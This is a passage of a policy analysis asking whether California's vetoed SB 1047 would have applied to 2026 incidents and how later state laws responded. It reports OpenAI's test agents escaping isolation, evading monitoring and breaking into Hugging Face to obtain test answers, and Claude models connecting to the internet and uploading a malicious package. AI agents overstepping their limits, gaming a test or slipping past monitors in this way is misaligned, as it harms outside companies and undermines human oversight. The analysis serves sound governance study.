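Before Kaplan's disclosure, Nesov had guessed that GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 might have taken about 1.3 × 10^27 operations to train. That guess would have to be thirteen times too high for the model to fall below the threshold of 10^26. His later figure for Fable 5 was about a quarter of his earlier guess for Mythos 5, and reducing the GPT-5.6 guess by the same proportion would still leave it above 3 × 10^26. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February of breaking SB 53, OpenAI replied that it had complied and did not argue that its models were too small for the law to cover.

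OpenAI could still have made the state prove the point. The developer assessed its own training cost, and a dispute over the figure would have delayed any lawsuit. The unreleased model might have been new or a modified copy of an existing one. If it was a copy that OpenAI had fine-tuned for less than $10 million, the drafting gap for cheap fine-tuning could have excluded it. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the state would not have had to rely on the unreleased model alone.

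Wiener is very probably right on this point, though OpenAI has not published the number that would settle it.

### Whether the attack was a reportable incident

The amended bill listed four kinds of AI safety incident. One describes the events at Hugging Face particularly well.

| Kind of incident | Fit with the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| A model acts on its own, other than at a user's request | Good. OpenAI asked the agents to pass a test, not to attack a company, though it could say they were pursuing the task it had set |
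| Someone steals, misuses or gains access to the model's weights, or the weights escape | Poor. Agents reaching another company's systems is different from the weights leaving OpenAI |
| Technical or administrative controls fail critically | Very good. The isolation failed and OpenAI's monitoring missed the attack |
| Someone uses the model without permission to cause or materially enable critical harm | Poor. The damage was nowhere near mass casualties or $500 million |

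The incident also had to be one that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm, and this is the weakest part of Wiener's claim. OpenAI could have argued that the attack revealed a risk without increasing it. The agents were just as capable the day before, and they were attempting to get test answers. Once OpenAI understood the problem, it could make a repeat less likely, so on this view the attack might even have reduced the risk.

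The reply is that risk was higher during the attack. For several days, hundreds of agents that nobody at OpenAI was controlling had access to other companies' systems. The agents had also found logins to four other services, according to the attorneys general. A similar group of agents might have damaged something far more important than a test. The part of the critical-harm definition on models acting with little oversight did not require a target like Hugging Face to be critical infrastructure. The bill also set no minimum size for the increase in risk. The word "demonstrably" concerns how well the state could prove that increase.

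That reply seems stronger, especially on a broad reading of the act. But the Office of Emergency Services interpreted a fairly similar phrase in SB 53 and decided that no report was due. A cautious company lawyer might have reached the same conclusion about SB 1047. The reports would have gone to the Attorney General, who has since sued OpenAI over the attack and would probably have read the act more broadly.

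### The exemption for reasonable evaluation

The bill exempted use "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of a model from both its ban on dangerous models and its duty to assess a model for critical harm before using it. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test, which the bill expected developers to do. The company could also have argued that it had to switch off some safeguards to measure what the agents could do. If a test that went wrong lost its exemption, companies would have had a reason to avoid the most revealing tests.

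Wiener's side could have argued that testing agents' ability to attack computer systems, without confirming that the agents could not reach the internet, was not a "reasonable" evaluation, and that the ban therefore covered OpenAI's use of the model. The state would then have had to show an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is much harder than showing that a test was careless. A judge might also have read "reasonable evaluation" as describing the purpose of the work, which was legitimate here.

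OpenAI would probably have won the argument about the ban, but the exemption did not cover the whole bill. The 72-hour reporting duty applied to every safety incident affecting a covered model, including incidents during tests. The duties that began before training also had no exemption for evaluation. The amended bill therefore covered internal testing better than SB 53's incident rules do, even though its strongest prohibition did not apply to that testing.

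### What OpenAI had to do before training

The duty to have cybersecurity protections would have made little difference, although it sounds the most relevant. It aimed to stop people from stealing, misusing or tampering with a model, not to stop a model from attacking other people. The duty to be able to shut the model down would also have made little difference, because OpenAI could presumably stop its own agents once it knew what they were doing.

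The safety and security protocol offered a better case, because it had to cover the risks of "developing and operating" covered models, which includes testing them. If OpenAI's protocol had included the promises about secure testing and monitoring that California accuses it of breaking in its lawsuit, the state could have proved a violation without showing how likely a catastrophe was. OpenAI might have written the protocol more cautiously, but publishing a plan for testing dangerous abilities without promising either isolation or monitoring would have been awkward.

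The bill also imposed a general duty to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks. Containing the agents was surely an appropriate measure. But section 22603(a) introduced all these duties with the words "before beginning to initially train". OpenAI could have argued that it had adequate plans when training began and that a mistake in a test, say, more than a year later was a separate matter. That argument is weaker because the bill also required developers to re-evaluate their safeguards every year.

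OpenAI could also have pointed to its rivals, because the bill made comparison with similar developers relevant to reasonable care. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their own models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. But a court could have found that the whole industry had neglected a cheap precaution, as in the case of the tugboat that lacked a radio. The earlier notes and disconnected monitors would have made it harder for OpenAI to call the attack unforeseeable.

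### Whether a fine or an injunction could have followed

The attack probably did the kind of harm the bill required for its main fine. Breaking into a company to take test answers looks like theft or misappropriation of property, and any damage to Hugging Face's systems would also count. If OpenAI had promised in its protocol to monitor the agents but hadn't, the state could have argued that proper monitoring would have stopped the attack. OpenAI would have replied that the agents might have evaded it anyway.

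At Clark's lower price, 3 × 10^26 operations would cost $210 million, so the highest fine for a first violation would have been $21 million. With Nesov's earlier guess of 1.3 × 10^27 operations, the highest fine would have been $91 million. Both fines are far above SB 53's cap.

A late report alone would have been harder to punish. Hugging Face had already detected the attack by the time OpenAI knew about it, so a delay in telling the Attorney General would not have caused the theft. The state could only have sought an injunction unless the delay itself endangered the public. A company unsure whether an incident was serious enough to report would have risked little by not reporting it.

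Under the amended bill, the Attorney General could have asked a judge to halt similar tests until OpenAI proved that it could contain them. The Iowa Attorney General and the others demanded much the same thing under existing law, and California's lawsuit also seeks an injunction. The bill would have added a claim closely suited to the facts, but the state already had other claims.

Wiener's claim holds up if "covered" means that the bill's duties would have applied and the state would have had a credible case, but it is too strong if "covered" means that OpenAI would clearly have broken the law.

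### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic disclosed similar failures at about the same time. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) noted in the AI safety newsletter *AISN #79* that agents from both companies had broken into other companies' systems from supposedly secure environments. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described four cases involving Claude models. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to hide their actions.

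Under the amended bill, whether Anthropic had to report the incident could have depended on which Claude model was involved. Mythos 5 was probably a covered model, but a smaller Claude model might have done the same thing without triggering the duty. Anthropic had also asked the models to attack what it described as simulated targets, so it could argue more convincingly than OpenAI that they were acting at a user's request. The configuration error still looks like a critical failure of controls. It is even less certain than in the Hugging Face incident that the error demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, except perhaps through the malicious package, which could have spread to other people's computers.

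These cases also show a limit of the 72-hour reporting rule. The 72 hours would have begun when a developer learned of an incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe one had occurred, so a developer that did not examine its test records might never have had anything to report. The bill's general duties to manage risk would have given developers some reason to examine those records, but the reporting rule did not require this.

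### Whether the bill would have prevented the attack

A report in July would have come too late. Hugging Face and the FBI already knew about the attack, and OpenAI soon described it publicly. The Attorney General would have learned of it a little sooner, and perhaps in more detail.

A report in the spring might have made a difference. Pho reported that OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May, but the later investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, covered only 26 June to 13 July. If the activity in May amounted to a critical failure of controls, OpenAI would have had to report it to the state several weeks before the attack. Someone senior at OpenAI would have had to decide what had gone wrong, and the Attorney General could have asked what the company was doing about it. Simply asking whether the test environment was really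 isolated might have been enough to prevent the attack.

It might also have led to nothing. OpenAI could have decided that odd behaviour in a test did not demonstrably increase the risk of a catastrophe. The Attorney General had no technical team to challenge that view, and even the fast-moving Uber case took about three months to produce an injunction. He would also have had many reports to sort through. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to decide how to sort incident information by urgency under SB 53.

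The rule would probably have made more difference to incidents that companies kept quiet. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May and used it as a message board. Executives learned of this weeks before the public did. Under the amended bill, they would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General if the incident was serious enough to qualify. But they learned of it only weeks before September, so their report might not have reached him before the attack on Hugging Face.

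The prospect of a fine might have encouraged OpenAI to check its test environment more carefully. If there was a 2% chance of an escape that would bring a $21 million fine, the expected fine would be $420,000, which might cover the cost of an outside team to look for weaknesses. But OpenAI already had good reasons to avoid a public scandal and a lawsuit from Hugging Face, and those had not been enough. It seems not to have looked carefully enough, and a fine would help with that only if it led managers to give someone the time and authority to look.

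Calvin's argument for the bill rests more on audits and safety duties than on incident reports. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent a loss of control. An audit in the first half of 2026 might have found the poor containment, but a company could probably have waited until December to hire its auditor. An audit after the attack would have been more certain to add information, because METR and Redwood Research had agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. SB 1047 would have required an auditor to assess the company's compliance and internal controls, and OpenAI could not have excluded those subjects.

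The other companies might have benefited most from an early report. A warning in May that agents were getting around their controls could have led Anthropic and Meta to check their own test environments. But the amended bill had dropped the Frontier Model Division, whose anonymised incident reports were the obvious way to pass on such a warning. The bill did not exempt incident reports from California's public records law, as SB 53 does, so a journalist or a rival could have asked for one. But they would have had to suspect that it existed, and the Attorney General could have tried to withhold it while he investigated.

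## Whether a weakened law would have led to stronger law or delayed it

Signing the amended bill would also have affected what legislators did next, though its critics were unsure how. Eleveld and Jaisimha, who thought the August amendments had wrecked the bill, hoped that a signed SB 1047 would give California a foundation to build on, but feared that legislators would decide it "took care of all that" and neglect AI in later sessions.

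The hopeful prediction is that a weakened law would have led to a stronger one, because laws are easier to amend than to create. Once a law defines which models and harms it covers, a legislator who wants stricter rules can change a number or add a clause. Officials can see from companies' filings what is going wrong, and an agency already has staff who know the subject. The amended bill also provided for some revision, since GovOps's yearly updates would have required state officials to reconsider the risks every year.

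The pessimistic prediction, that a weakened law would have delayed a stronger one, is based on legislators' limited time and goodwill. After a year of fighting over SB 1047, few would have wanted to reopen it. Companies could have asked them to wait and see how the law worked, and a governor who had signed it could have cited it whenever somebody demanded stronger rules.

Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, suggested after the veto that the failed bill could still be useful. They wanted future bills to keep a mandatory baseline of transparency and diligence, and thought the yearly audits and statements of compliance were worth considering again. They attributed part of the controversy to the first version's perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language, which a new bill could leave out.

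Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so nobody can test either prediction on it. The nearest substitute is SB 53, a weaker law that he signed.

### From the veto to three state laws

The academics whom Newsom asked for advice after the veto focused on powerful general-purpose models and left most applications aside, according to the *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Mowshowitz had expected them to concentrate on particular uses of AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the group published that June, recommended outside verification of companies' claims, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. The amended SB 1047 had contained a version of all three.

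Even the phrase "trust but verify" carried over from SB 1047 to SB 53. Kohler and Klaus used it to describe SB 1047 in October 2024, before they joined Ziosi and colleagues in crediting the expert report with first outlining that approach, which is behind SB 53.

SB 53 followed three months after the expert report, with much of the verification removed. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill already prescribed no particular standards for companies' safety plans. By September, legislators had dropped the audits and raised the revenue threshold for large developers, which the committee said was to address opposition concerns. But they made one definition stricter, lowering the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths in the July bill to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in the final law.

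New York followed a similar path but started with a more ambitious bill. In June 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported. SB 1047 contained a similar ban. New York enacted the law in December, three months after Newsom signed SB 53, and then overhauled it to match California's more closely. The final version does not ban risky releases. Negotiators also quietly removed the bill's initial audit requirement after months of heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). New York did add an office to oversee developers, which California's legislators had deleted from SB 1047.

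Illinois then restored the audits in SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 after a unanimous vote in the state House and a nearly unanimous one in the Senate (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). Most of the technology industry lobbied against it, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to have a safety framework and commission audits start only in January 2028, two years after SB 1047's audits would have started (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

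*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the three laws together as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) goes further and says they look like a deliberately coordinated set, in which New York contributed the oversight office and Illinois the audits. Opponents see the same pattern, and the R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* complains about mandates spreading from state to state.

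This is good evidence for the foundation argument. Illinois legislators voted in May 2026, about two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so that attack cannot explain why they went further than California. They could copy from two existing laws and spend their effort on the new part.

The New York case suggests instead that a weak law can hold back stronger ones. A weak law in one state can become the model for others, and a governor or an industry lobbyist can then ask why anyone needs more. This differs from the complacency that Eleveld and Jaisimha feared, because New York's legislators did not think the problem was solved. They passed a strong bill and ended up with one much closer to California's. The lobbying might have weakened the bill just as much without SB 53, which may only have supplied convenient wording.

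If the template effect is real, it counts in favour of signing SB 1047. New York negotiators looking for a compromise in late 2025 would have had a California law with a duty of reasonable care, a ban on unreasonably risky releases and yearly audits, and could have matched it while keeping New York's own ban. But other states might have treated SB 1047 as a warning, and SB 53 may have been easy to copy because it was modest. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, Associated Press, June 2026) reported that state legislators had retreated from wide-ranging AI bills after governors vetoed or derailed them, and were returning with narrower ones.

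### What California proposed after the 2026 incidents

On 18 September 2026 Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gives as its background the summer's hacking by AI agents and several apparent attempts to use AI products to create biological weapons. The order gave GovOps until 16 November to advise on at least four changes to state law:

- placing independent evaluators inside the offices of large developers;
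- having outsiders verify companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and checking regularly that it works;
- adding loss-of-control incidents to those that companies must report.

The amended SB 1047 had already at least partly dealt with the last three. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, CalMatters, 2026) reported that Newsom was reviving measures from the bill he had vetoed. Newsom also raised the possibility of a special legislative session.

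GovOps's answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The table compares its recommendations, as California's governor summarised them, with SB 1047.

| Recommendation | Amended SB 1047 | Earlier versions |
|---|---|---|
| The state sets baseline safety standards for all AI companies | Reasonable care, with nonbinding guidance, for covered models only | Reasonable assurance, also with nonbinding guidance |
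| Independent testing during training, development and deployment | A yearly audit of compliance, but developers ran their own tests | A committee proposal to require an auditor's certificate before release, from 2028 |
| Wider reporting of safety incidents | Reports within 72 hours, including failed controls and models acting on their own | Similar reports, sent to the Frontier Model Division |
| Companies have verified plans to contain and shut down their models | A shutdown capability and written conditions for using it, which auditors would have checked | The same capability, with audits from 2028 |
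| The state can order an immediate shutdown in an emergency | No; the Attorney General would have had to ask a judge | Court-ordered shutdown after harm or an imminent threat; the Division would have issued guidance on what the Governor could order |
| The state can cap AI that designs its own successors | No; protocols only had to address the risk of a model helping to create another dangerous one | No cap, but the March 2024 version banned training while an unreasonable risk remained |

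The amended bill came closest to what GovOps wanted on incident reporting and shutdown plans, and would have provided most of it two years earlier. It would have provided only part of what GovOps wanted on independent testing, because its auditors would not have had to test models themselves.

Three recommendations go beyond every version in the table. No version let officials write binding technical standards for developers, and even the July text left shutdown orders to judges. An official who can act immediately could stop an attack by runaway agents within hours, whereas the Uber injunction took about three months. But the official could also switch off a service that hospitals or power companies depend on. SB 1047 at least required developers to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when shutting a model down.

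The cap would apply to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human help. The Governor's summary describes a power to limit the development and use of such systems. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI described the cap as a ban, as quoted in Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

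The August 2024 amendments removed surprisingly little of what California now wants back, apart from emergency planning and shutdown as a named court remedy. The amended bill still required incident reports, a shutdown capability and audits, which California lost when Newsom vetoed it.

### Whether the earlier laws or the incidents were responsible

If the complacency argument says that a weak law shuts down debate for years, SB 53 is a clear counterexample. Within a year of signing it, Newsom had ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said that trust comes from "verification, not pinky promises", according to Newsroom America, and he has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027.

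But the incidents alone might have been enough to reopen the debate. Members of Congress reacted in much the same way, even though Congress had no frontier AI law to build on. In August 2026 Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, because of the Hugging Face attack (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). It is hard to attribute his request to SB 53.

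California's record before the summer is less impressive. The two auditing bills Newsom signed that September did not require frontier developers to hire an auditor. Without the attacks, California might have left SB 53 unchanged for several more years.

SB 53 seems to have influenced the form of the response more than the decision to respond. It already required companies to publish frameworks and report incidents, so Newsom could ask in his order who should verify the frameworks and which incidents to add. After the Office of Emergency Services decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, legislators had a specific definition to fix. Without a reporting law, they would first have had to argue about whether companies should report anything.

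SB 1047 might have provided an even better starting point. In September 2026, GovOps would have been preparing its first auditor rules and safety guidance, with experts on the Board of Frontier Models to approve them. Newsom instead had to give GovOps two months to consult outside experts. Some of the rules might have been ready when the attacks happened if the agency had started early, but if it had left the work until just before the deadline, the state would have had little more than the board.

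A few audit reports and a year or more of incident reports would probably have helped more. Officials deciding in late 2026 whether to require independent testing could have read what auditors had found at several companies. The amended SB 1047 would have started producing, a year sooner, the kind of evidence Ziosi and colleagues want from SB 53, with auditors as an additional source.

On the other hand, SB 1047 could have caused more complacency than SB 53 did. SB 53 was clearly mainly a transparency law. SB 1047 had a duty of care, a ban on dangerous releases, audits and a board, so it would have been easier to mistake for a complete system. After the Hugging Face attack, Newsom could have said that the Attorney General already had the powers he needed and should use them. That might have been true, in which case there would have been less reason to pass another law.

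The incidents could also have discredited the law. If OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face eighteen months after SB 1047 took effect, opponents would have said that regulation had failed, and supporters that the August amendments had made the law too weak. Legislators could have agreed with either side.

One sequence of events cannot show which of these possibilities is right. The delays the veto caused are easier to measure. It delayed published safety plans by up to a year, and audits, which California still does not require, by nearly a year so far. The incidents may have led Newsom to propose more than SB 1047 contained, but his proposals are not yet law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both lost important provisions before they reached their final form, and the GovOps recommendations could too.

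### Whether the bill would have survived federal pre-emption

SB 1047 might not have led to stronger law if the federal government had overridden it. Under section 22609 of the California Legislature's enrolled text, the act would not have applied to the extent that federal law pre-empted (took precedence over) it. Another clause would have kept the remaining provisions in force if a court struck some down. A federal law on model testing might therefore have displaced SB 1047's testing duties but left its whistleblower protections in force.

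The first serious threat to SB 1047 would have come in mid-2025, when President Trump's spending package included a moratorium on state AI regulation. California's expert group published its report while Congress was considering the moratorium. Government Technology quoted the group's argument that states could make careful policies while leaving a path for federal rules that gave "a comparable degree of protection". The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, so it would probably have failed even if SB 1047 had been in force, although AI companies would have had more reason to lobby for it.

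In December 2025 Trump tried again with an executive order against state AI laws. He argued that excessive state regulation would hold back innovation and leave companies, especially start-ups, facing 50 different sets of rules, according to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but this one told federal lawyers to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money.

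The order did not deter the states much. Six months later, Levy found states increasingly passing the kind of law Trump had warned against. Illinois legislators approved their audit law with bipartisan support, and its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press that her state was "pretty independent" (Fortune (2026)). SB 53 also stayed in force.

SB 1047 would have been a more attractive target for a federal lawsuit than SB 53, because it could have stopped a company from releasing a model anywhere. Federal lawyers could have argued that California was regulating commerce nationwide. They would have had more trouble arguing that federal law already covered the subject, since Congress had passed no law on frontier safety. A court might have suspended the release ban during the case but left the duty to publish a protocol in place.

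The later California, New York and Illinois laws let developers meet some state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026). SB 1047 had no such provision, so companies would usually have had to comply with both state and federal rules, which would have given them another reason to ask Congress for a single national law.

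By December 2026 the danger that Congress would override state AI laws looked smaller than it had in 2025. None of the three main federal proposals on frontier AI, which include a revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Some opponents of state regulation still want an override. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that a federal framework would help consumers and industry only if it replaced the patchwork of state laws. Supporters of a federal bill might still have to accept an override to get it passed.

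SB 1047 would probably still have been in force in December 2026, though its release ban might have been in litigation. Its audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections would have been easier to defend, because Illinois has since adopted its own versions and the federal government has not blocked them.
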